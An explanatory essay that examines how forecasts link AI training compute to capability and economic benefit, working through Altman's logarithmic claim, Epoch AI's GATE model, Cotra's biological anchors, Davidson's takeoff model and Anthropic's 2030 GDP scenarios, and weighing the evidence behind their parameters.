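# Forecasting the benefits of AI from computing power: how the models are built and what evidence supports them

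## What does a forecast from compute to benefit claim?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from computing power. Companies build systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT by training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Models trained with more arithmetic have generally been more capable. So a forecaster estimates how much computing power companies will buy, uses that to estimate what their AI systems will be able to do (the capability link), and then estimates how much people will gain from what the systems can do (the value link). Anyone who forecasts benefit from computing power is making a claim about both links, even if they discuss only one.

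Five terms recur in these forecasting models. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. That was about 70 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-3.

*Effective compute* also counts better methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less training, and a forecaster can treat the saving as extra hardware. Ord gives an example using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Training compute grew fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year (4 × 3).

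*Capability* is what a system can do, as estimated from tests. It has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical framework for combining many tests into a single scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is based on that framework. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of about 154 on the index, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. Converting that score into dollars or years of life requires a further model.

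*Benefit* is the gain to people from AI, less the harm, whether or not it appears in economic statistics. Suppose someone would pay up to $10 a month for a chatbot that she gets for free, and its mistakes cost her $2 a month. Her benefit is $8 a month, even though she has bought nothing.

The last term is *elasticity*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, holding other inputs fixed. If the elasticity of benefit to compute is 0.5, one per cent more compute brings half a per cent more benefit. When the output is a power of the input, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the same at every level of input and equals the exponent a. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one per cent more compute brings 0.1 per cent more capability, and one per cent more capability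 brings five per cent more benefit, the elasticity of benefit to compute is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

### Altman's version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the shortest statement of such a model in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute used to run the model). He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He called the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential in nature", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

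The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Write R for resources, I for intelligence and V for value. With a base-10 logarithm the capability link is

I = log10(R)

so each further point of intelligence costs ten times the resources of the one before. For the value link, take a plain exponential first and leave "super" for later:

V = 10^(kI)

Here k is a constant that somebody would have to measure. Putting the first formula into the second gives V = 10^(k × log10(R)), which is just

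V = R^k

The logarithm and the exponential have cancelled. Value is a power of resources, and k is its elasticity. If all the resources grow in step, one can speak of compute for short, and the results look like this:

| k | Value after 10 times the compute | Value after 100 times the compute | Value per unit of compute after 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 0.32 times |
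| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 3.2 times |

Every row has the same capability link, with the same steeply diminishing returns. But each further unit of compute adds less value than the one before when k is 0.5, and more when k is 1.5. A forecaster therefore needs to know the value link as well as the capability link to tell whether the value of each further unit will fall or rise.

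Ord reaches the same conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. He looks at OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, where accuracy on a hard mathematics test for high-school students rises in a straight line, but only because the compute axis is logarithmic. Steady gains in accuracy took exponentially growing compute, which computer scientists would ordinarily read as a sign that a method is failing. He argues that better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and the growth remains exponential. But in the Forethought essay, Ord also allows that financial returns might rise very quickly with technical quality. If they rose faster than the resources did, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. In the notation above, he is describing a logarithmic capability link together with a k above 1, and the two are compatible.

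Elasticities illustrate the same point. At R = 10^25 FLOP, intelligence on Altman's formula is 25, and one per cent more compute raises it by only 0.017 per cent. With k at 1.5, the elasticity of value to intelligence at that level is about 86, and multiplying 0.017 by 86 gives 1.5. If compute is counted in units of 10^20 FLOP instead, intelligence becomes 5 and the two elasticities become about 0.087 and 17, but their product is still 1.5. Only the product is meaningful, because the units of capability are arbitrary. The elasticity of the capability link alone can be made as small or as large as one likes by changing those units.

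### What "super-exponential" adds

A plain exponential gives a constant k. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, k rises with intelligence, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by more than the last one did. For example, if V = 10^(0.1 × I²), with I counted in tenfold increases in compute above some starting level, the first increase multiplies value by about 1.3, the third by 3.2 and the sixth by 12.6. The sixth is the first in which value grows by more than compute. Reaching the end of it takes a million times the starting compute, or ten years of fourfold annual growth.

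If "super-exponential" means faster than every exponential, Altman's claim implies that value eventually outgrows resources, but not that this happens before the money or electricity runs out. On a looser reading, k only has to keep rising, and value might never outgrow resources, because k could rise from 0.3 towards 0.6 without ever reaching 1.

The word also depends on the scale used for intelligence. If R itself were called "intelligence", the same value would be an ordinary power of intelligence rather than an exponential function of it. A forum post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, argues that the logarithmic scale is the natural one because success rates on tests follow similar symmetrical S-curves when plotted against it. Its author grants that any other scale that preserves the ordering is formally just as valid. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of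 Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write that Altman's claim "does not seem well-defined", which seems right unless the claim is read together with his logarithmic scale for intelligence.

Altman gives no measurement of k. He reports that the price per token (the small chunk of text in which companies bill for AI) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but he gives no figure for value and doesn't say what unit it comes in. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader tries the simplest guess, which is that value is proportional to time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If human labour costs the same per hour however long the task, a model that handles tasks twice as long would be worth exactly twice as much, which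 can't pay for more than a doubling of compute costs. The reader calls this an implausible simplification and asks whether anyone has evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

There is also reason to think k might fall. In a reply to a comment, the forum post's author suggests that the first systems to reach a new level of difficulty will find many easy, valuable problems there. The gain would then shrink once that level became common. Altman's claim requires the opposite, or at least that new problems grow in value faster than the easy ones run out.

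Even knowing k would not be enough to get from Altman's formula to his conclusion about investment. His R combines data and compute, and the elasticity for compute alone, with data held fixed, could well be smaller. His V is value to society, but investors keep only the part they can charge for. The falling cost of AI also gives them a reason to wait as well as to spend, since the same level of AI will cost a tenth as much to use next year.

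### What people use such models for

Investors and AI companies use these forecasts to decide how much to spend, so they need to know the slope of the value link, meaning how much more money the next increase in capability would bring in. Hao and Merrill model a single company that chooses how large a language model to train and then sells its output. Most of their inputs are fairly uncontroversial. The difficult one is a parameter, gamma, which sets how quickly the price customers will pay flattens out as quality improves. The price rises in proportion to quality at gamma = −1, and only with the logarithm of quality at gamma = 0.

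Hao and Merrill take estimates that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and ask whether a profit-maximising company would let it grow so fast. The answer depends on gamma, a parameter of the value link. At gamma = 0, their default guess, the upper limit is about 4.1-fold a year, so fivefold growth is too fast. At gamma = −1 the limit is 7.6-fold, well above the actual growth. The limit equals fivefold at a gamma of about −0.77. These exact figures deserve little weight because the limits are loose. As gamma approaches zero from below, for example, the paper's general formula gives a limit near 1.4, compared with 4.1 at zero. Still, the same spending can look sensible or excessive depending on gamma, and Hao and Merrill chose its default value as a weak prior. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, also makes investment respond to the economic effects of AI.

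Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone takes less information. The forecaster picks a threshold, then estimates how much compute it requires and when companies will have that much. In May 2023 Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* did this for "transformative AI", which it defined mainly by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent. Its author estimated that training such a system with 2023 methods would take around 10^32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude. GPT-4's training run was 6.7 orders of magnitude short of that. If effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, the gap would close in a little over six years, in 2029. That was the single most likely year in the author's distribution, but his median was 2045 because he allowed for regulation, other delays and doubt about the model itself. He gave a 47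 per cent chance of arrival before 2043. This kind of forecast needs only one point on the value link, the capability at which growth takes off, and does not need k.

A third use is to estimate the benefits that would be lost or delayed by slowing AI development. AI companies are now discussing slowdowns themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Anyone weighing such a limit needs to compare the whole path of AI development with the slowdown to the whole path without it.

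*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers how slower compute growth affects capability. In its model, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time that horizons take to double. The value lost to the delay again depends on k. Losing one year of fourfold compute growth leaves value at half of what it would have been if k is 0.5, and at an eighth if k is 1.5. These figures exclude the benefit of any harm avoided by the slower path, which is the reason for slowing down.

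### Measured, assumed or borrowed

The parts of these models have very different support, which a formula doesn't show. Some are measurements, others are assumptions that the modeller finds reasonable, and a few are analogies from another field. *Three Observations* contains all three. Altman's price figures are measurements. His logarithm relies on scaling laws, the measured regularities between compute and a model's error in predicting text, and on the assumption that lower error amounts to more intelligence. The super-exponential link to value is entirely an assumption. He uses an analogy with the transistor to describe how the gains might spread through the economy.

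Epoch AI's framework has a similar mixture, though it looks like a single calculation. Its growth rates for spending and hardware come from historical data. Its training requirement depends on the assumption that a system is at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell their work apart. Its figure for the size of a future AI workforce relies on an estimate from neuroscience that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Dividing the capacity of all the AI hardware in the world in 2023, perhaps 10^22 operations a second, by that estimate gives ten million human-equivalent workers. This assumes that software could do a person's work at the brain's rate of operations, which the author calls a bold assumption for the near term.

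It may be possible to replace an assumption with a measurement without first having a full theory of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues, writing about how AI capability speeds up AI research, concede that they and others understand "the returns to intelligence" poorly. They add that it may still be possible to measure the elasticity, because that only requires observing how much the output changes when capability changes.

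## How do existing models get from compute to economic output?

Altman's argument doesn't quantify the link from capability to value, but *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI published in March 2025, quantifies every link. It is an integrated assessment model, which joins a technical process to an economic one, as climate economists do when they connect emissions to warming and warming to lost output. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment in AI instead of taking it as an input.

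In *GATE*, spending on chips and research produces effective compute, and the amount of effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how much of each it does. That work adds to world output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The forecast depends on the model's inputs, which anyone can change in an online simulator.

### From money to effective compute

The first module starts with prices. Nvidia's H100, a common AI training chip, costs about $40,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second, which comes to roughly 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI puts the world's initial spending on such hardware at $200 billion a year. Both figures are rough but based on observation.

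Research then raises the amount of effective compute that a dollar buys. Better hardware gives more FLOP per dollar, though only on chips that companies buy from then on. Better software makes every installed chip go further. For software efficiency S, the rule is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only about 10 per cent. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of efficiency lowers that growth rate by about 20 per cent, because improvements get harder to find. Epoch AI sets θ so that efficiency initially grows by 70 per cent a year.

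The value of λ, a parameter for the world's AI research, is based loosely on Stockfish, a chess program that provides by far the best data on how research effort turns into better software. Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.4 from the Stockfish data and multiplied it by 0.35 to convert from researchers' labour to money.

Several factors slow the process. Efficiency gains shrink towards zero as hardware and software approach assumed ceilings. The default ceiling for software is ten thousand times its 2025 level, although the figure in the explanatory note is a hundred thousand. Epoch AI calls this parameter highly speculative. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year, a rate Epoch AI took from chip failures in the Titan supercomputer.

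The remaining choice is how to divide compute between training and inference. A system needs to be trained only once, since a company can copy it as often as it likes, but every task it performs uses more inference compute. One can partly replace the other, because a system that runs for longer on a problem can match one with more training. By default, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Inference compute can increase by a factor of at most 100,000, which is equivalent to making the largest training run about 316 times larger.

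### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second module contains the capability link, and here the measurements mostly stop. Imagine all the tasks that people do for pay, lined up from the easiest for AI to the hardest. Equation 13 of the *GATE* paper gives the share f that AI can do when the most capable system has effective compute C, with any stretching from inference included:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log10(C) − log10(T) + Δ) / Δ

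The formula applies when C lies between T/10^Δ and T. Below that range f stays at f₀, and above it f is 1. The three parameters are

- f₀, the share of tasks that AI can already do at the start
- T, the effective compute at which AI can do every task
- Δ, the "FLOP gap", which is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where f starts to rise and full automation.

For example, if T is 10^35 FLOP, the gap is 8 orders of magnitude and the initial share is 5 per cent, automation starts to rise at 10^27 FLOP. A system at 10^31 FLOP is halfway across the gap, so it can do the original 5 per cent of tasks and half of the other 95 per cent, or 52.5 per cent in total. If T is 10^38 FLOP instead, automation starts to rise only at 10^30 FLOP, so the same system is one-eighth of the way across and can do about 17 per cent of tasks.

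| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share automated if T = 10^35 | Share automated if T = 10^38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5% | 5% |
| 10^29 | 29% | 5% |
| 10^31 | 52.5% | 17% |
| 10^33 | 76% | 41% |
| 10^35 | 100% | 64% |

Inside the gap, every tenfold increase in compute raises the share of tasks by the same number of percentage points, 11.9 in this example. Altman also uses a logarithm, but for intelligence, which lacks the natural unit that a share of tasks has. Epoch AI chose a straight line on this logarithmic scale because it is simple to work with, and the paper notes that the model could use any other curve instead.

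Nobody has counted the tasks that AI can do, so Epoch AI infers the initial share, f₀, from spending. It fixes the other parameters and solves for the f₀ at which the model economy spends the same share of its output on computing as the real one does. The paper's appendix describes a slightly different calculation, which uses computing's share of world output in the 2000s, about 0.1 per cent. It also cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the task content of production changed by about 10 per cent between 1987 and 2017. Both approaches give an initial share of about 10 per cent, which is the default. An f₀ inferred from spending depends on the rest of the model, so the same spending data would have implied a different share if Epoch AI had assumed a different cost of running AI.

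The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI took it from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and evolution. The simulator accepts values from 10^33 to 10^41.

The FLOP gap comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI expresses it as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and T. The default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap about six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI based this default on publications that expected substantial automation, or at least the potential for it, within the next decade. A decade of growth on current trends would bring training runs to about 10^30.5 FLOP, so Epoch AI places the start of further automation there, six orders of magnitude below T.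 The model's date for when AI will begin to transform the economy therefore rests partly on a prior judgement about that date. The simulation can move the date, because spending responds to incentives and inference compute can substitute for some training compute, but the result still depends heavily on that judgement.

T matters even more. With the gap held at 55 per cent of the distance, a system at 10^32 FLOP can do about 78 per cent of tasks if T is 10^33, 32 per cent if T is at its default, and only the initial 10 per cent if T is 10^41. *GATE* lets users set T to any of these values.

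Even when AI can do a task, doing a lot of it also takes enough compute. *GATE* therefore calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the inference compute assigned to it by the amount needed to match one human worker. By default, that amount ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, based on early software for reading printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on an adjusted estimate of the brain's operations. Epoch AI assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year was available to run AI in 2025. That could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks but only ten thousand for the hardest, even if a system capable of the hardest tasks existed.

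### From tasks to output, and back to investment

In the third module, digital workers add to the human workforce on the tasks that AI can do. Output then depends on capital and on a combination of all the tasks, in which extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Epoch AI sets the parameter that controls the strength of this effect at −0.65. It borrows this value too, taking a midpoint between estimates that Knoblach and colleagues (2019) made for the economy as a whole.

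In *GATE*, workers displaced by automation either all stop working or, by default, all move to the remaining tasks. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks while capital stayed fixed, output would be double that of an economy without automation in the first case and roughly triple in the second.

With these pieces one can work out what the model implies for k, the elasticity of value to compute from Altman's argument. Keep the simplifications of unlimited AI labour, fixed capital and workers who all move. Output is then proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65). At the default settings each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to f, which gives

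k ≈ 0.11 / (1 − f)

So k is 0.12 when AI can do a tenth of all tasks, 0.22 when it can do half, and exceeds 1 only when it can do more than 89 per cent. The first tenfold increase in compute after the threshold raises output by 36 per cent, and the fifth multiplies it by 3.3. "Super-exponential" value requires k to rise like this. But the rise results from an automation line that Epoch AI drew for convenience and a substitution parameter taken from elsewhere, so it isn't evidence for Altman's claim. The full simulation also limits AI labour and lets capital grow, so its elasticities will differ from these.

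Once AI can do every task, the need for human workers no longer limits output. An economy can then add labour as it adds machinery, by building more of it, and growth continues for as long as compute and capital can expand.

The model feeds economic output back into computing power through investment. An imaginary "social planner", a standard device in economics, takes the place of companies and investors. It divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner knows the whole future path of automation and chooses the division that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

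Real investors lack that foresight, and they capture only part of the benefit of research. In response, Epoch AI added two optional settings. One reduces the planner's expected return from research, by default to an eighth. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches every task. Even with this second setting, the actual automation curve in the simulation always reaches 100 per cent, so *GATE* cannot represent a world in which automation stalls.

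### Cotra, Davidson and their successors

In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated when companies would have enough effective compute to train a transformative system, with a median of 2050. The report did not forecast how the economy would develop before then.

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's method for the compute requirement and added a period of partial automation, described by the FLOP gap. In his version, the gap runs from AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can do all of them. He also let AI speed up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a newer forecasting model, Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI automates more of them, research effort grows, software becomes more efficient, and effective compute rises, which lets AI automate further tasks.

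*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model, with his own settings, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the work people can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the inputs without changing the model's structure moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same source reports that *GATE* gives 2034 at its median settings.

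The same account describes *GATE* as splitting AI research into tasks too, which doesn't match Epoch AI's paper. In *GATE*, progress in hardware and software depends on total research spending, and the paper states that it avoids tracking human or AI researchers. AI therefore speeds up AI research only by making the world richer and research more worth paying for, so *GATE* lacks the faster feedback loop central to Davidson's model.

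*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps that loop but sets the compute requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead of using estimates based on the brain, on the grounds that measured performance is now better evidence than biology. It still relies on a guess about which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. The model forecasts what AI can do but doesn't link that to economic output, so it can replace only part of the chain.

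### What GATE leaves out

Epoch AI lists many limitations of *GATE*, and they don't all bias its forecasts in the same direction. The model holds technology outside AI hardware and software fixed, so AI can't speed up research in medicine or materials, which probably makes its growth forecasts too low. It also ignores the supply of training data, which could make it predict automation too early, especially for work that depends on physical experiments.

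Because the model uses a single number for effective compute, it doesn't distinguish methods that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from methods that make new abilities possible. It also doesn't distinguish calculations that many chips can share from those that must happen one after another. The paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that the time needed to move data can severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. At the default settings, full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Inference can contribute a factor of 316, which leaves a training run of about 10^34 effective FLOP, and software improvements at their default ceiling reduce this to around 10^30 ordinary FLOP. Data movement could therefore start to limit training before the model economy reaches full automation.

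In the model, tasks differ only in how hard they are for AI. The model doesn't distinguish physical from mental work, though AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It adds no new tasks as old ones disappear, and it leaves out laws that reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model produces no wages, prices or interest rates. Epoch AI regrets this, since market prices reflect expectations about the future and could have provided an early test of the forecasts.

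Trying different parameter values won't solve these structural problems. There is also very little evidence for many of the parameters, including those of the automation function. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions stress-test influential compute-based models as thoroughly as climate models are tested, and compare their predictions with outcomes as they come in. Language models drafted most of that report, for the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed and checked the text. The recommendation covers compute-based models in general, and GATE's dependence on T and the FLOP gap is a good example of why someone should follow it.

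### Starting from capability instead

A model can avoid these parameters by leaving compute out, as *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does. Its model, built for the AI company Anthropic, starts with assumptions about what AI can do and works out what they would imply for the US economy in 2030. It covers only effects on "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 per cent of US workers.

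The size of the effect on productivity depends on the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the productivity gain from each use. Two more inputs describe what happens to workers: the fraction of AI use that replaces a person instead of helping one, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over.

Korinek and colleagues base the first two inputs on data from around mid-2026. AI affected 14 per cent of tasks, according to a measure of how people in different occupations use Anthropic's Claude at work. They estimate that people used AI for 10 per cent of the times they did those tasks, a deliberately conservative estimate from surveys in which 18 per cent of firms used AI. The gains per task draw on field trials and results from the most advanced firms. The 2030 values are assumptions, and they assign no probabilities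 to the three scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
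| Annual GDP growth on reaching 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. The GDP gains in the table are relative to a 2030 in which the economy has grown by 2 per cent a year without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, gives 2030 GDP in the three scenarios as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in 2025 dollars.

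The first step of the mechanism is a multiplication. In the substantial scenario AI affects 30 per cent of tasks and people use it 40 per cent of the time, so AI is involved in 12 per cent of all the work. The gain per use is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which is the 57 per cent in the table. Labour receives 60 per cent of income, and the rise in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, is therefore about

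0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 per cent. GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, and most of the difference comes from capital. When AI takes over a task, the work moves from people to equipment. Demand for capital rises, its owners earn more, and they supply more of it. By 2030 the capital stock is 13.8 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns a little over 40 per cent of income, so this adds between 5 and 6 per cent to output. A slight rise in unemployment takes a little away.

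The forecasts are sensitive to how readily people supply that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental cost. If it grew by only 1 per cent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21.3 per cent higher instead of 32.4 per cent. If investors would supply any amount at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43.3 per cent higher.

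Compute influences the model almost only through this parameter. The paper treats capital as a single good and does not separate chips from factories or offices. But it justifies the value of 3 by saying that AI's work relies largely on compute, which investors finance in a world market and companies can build in a year or two. Epoch AI drew the opposite conclusion about the same hardware, giving compute steeper expansion costs than other capital because chipmaking depends on a supply chain that is hard to enlarge. Economists could measure how easily compute can be expanded, and the forecasts of both models depend on it.

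GDP also doesn't measure how the gains are distributed. In the extreme scenario, total income from work is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, pay in other occupations is 33.6 per cent higher, and unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent.

This model also leaves out AI research that speeds itself up. Anthropic considers the extreme scenario likely to require AI that improves its own successors, but the model includes only the results of that process, as part of the assumed gain per task. In the model, AI also raises general research spending by making the economy larger, but this increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

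Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what they expected for AI's abilities, its use and the job market, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 per cent. These results reflect public expectations and are not evidence about which scenario is likely.

Economists who read a draft raised objections that Anthropic lists as unresolved. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

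The larger difficulty for a forecast that begins with compute is that the Anthropic model cannot be used to estimate the value of an extra unit of compute until its three main inputs are expressed as functions of compute. GATE's automation function could stand in for the first input, the share of tasks that AI affects, although it also covers physical work. GATE has no substitute for the second, adoption by firms, because its planner uses AI wherever it is worthwhile, with no delay while firms learn to adopt it. The third, the gain per use, has no direct counterpart in GATE, which counts digital workers instead.

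| | Davidson (2023) | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Returns to hardware research, from chip data for 2006–2022 | Price and speed of chips, spending on compute, largest training run, chip failure rates | Employment and job changes, use of Claude by occupation, use of AI by firms |
| Borrows | Compute for full automation, from Cotra's comparison with the brain | T from Cotra, the idea of a FLOP gap from Davidson, returns to research from a chess program, substitution between tasks from economy-wide estimates | Substitution between tasks, difficulty of finding new ideas |
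| Assumes | Size of the FLOP gap | Straight-line automation, size of the FLOP gap, a planner with foresight, no progress outside AI | Reach, use and gain per task in 2030, effects on workers, supply of capital, no automation of physical work |
| Lets the user choose | Parameter settings | Most parameters within set ranges, and optional settings for research incentives and uncertainty | Capability, adoption, productivity gain, degree of automation, ease of finding a new job |

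## What can an analogy establish?

Where these models lack data, their builders use analogies with things that are better understood. *GATE* bases its compute requirement on a comparison with the human brain and its overall structure on climate economics. Economists who expect the gains from AI to take a long time usually compare AI to electricity. Forecasters also draw on the history of research and of falling prices.

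An analogy is stronger evidence if the two cases share the mechanism that produces the result. It is also stronger if someone chose the comparison before anyone knew the outcome, because some past technology will fit almost any forecast. A forecaster can test the reasoning by checking whether it would have given roughly the right answer for another technology.

### The brain as a measure of compute

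*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. It starts with the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, within a range of 10^13 to 10^17. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors*, this estimate assumes that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each carries about one signal a second, which does roughly the work of one operation.

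This is only the cost of running a brain. To get to the cost of training an AI model, Cotra takes four more steps.

1. She assumes that the model needs ten times as many operations as the brain, because human designs are probably less efficient. That makes 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in a second.
2. Neural networks of a given type have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Cotra divides by about 30 and gets 3 × 10^14 parameters.
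3. Larger models need more training examples, and she uses a measured scaling law to estimate how many.
4. Each example lasts as long as it takes to find out whether the model did well, which she calls the effective horizon length. For predicting the next word that is about a second. For learning to plan like a person it could be years.

Training compute is the product of operations per second, seconds per example (the horizon) and the number of examples. With a 30-second horizon and about one example per parameter, it comes to 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or roughly 10^32 FLOP. An eight-hour horizon would require about a thousand times more. Cotra had no measurement of the horizon and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

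She also tried comparisons with a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution. The central estimates below come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's probabilities that each comparison is about right. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15 per cent to the short horizon and 20 to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's text.)

| Comparison | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
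| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Brain's operations, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

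The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every estimate is too low.

The top row shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because GPT-3 had already needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train the game-playing program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of values up to 10^27. She reasoned that some company would already have trained such a profitable system if it took so little compute. The final figure therefore depends partly on what AI had failed to do by 2020, as well as on biology.

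Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with mostly imaginary opponents, rejects forecasting AI by comparing computers with brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations only seems more reasonable because people know less about how brains compute.

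I think the objection is about half right. Operations seem a better choice than watts because measured scaling laws connect training operations to performance, and no such law exists for watts. But those laws apply to AI models, and the connection to the brain depends on Cotra's factor of ten for inefficient design, which is a guess.

Cotra tried the same reasoning on other animals, with mixed results. If evolution is the right comparison, AlphaStar's training amounted to less than one second of evolutionary history, and the program should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. AlphaStar could play a complex strategy game, so she concluded that the evolution figure was probably too high. The genome comparison, applied to a mouse, implied that about $2 million of training should already have produced a model that learns new games within minutes, but no such model existed.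 The brain-size comparison put the models of 2020 somewhere between bees and mice, which she didn't find obviously wrong. This is weak support for the comparison, because there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee.

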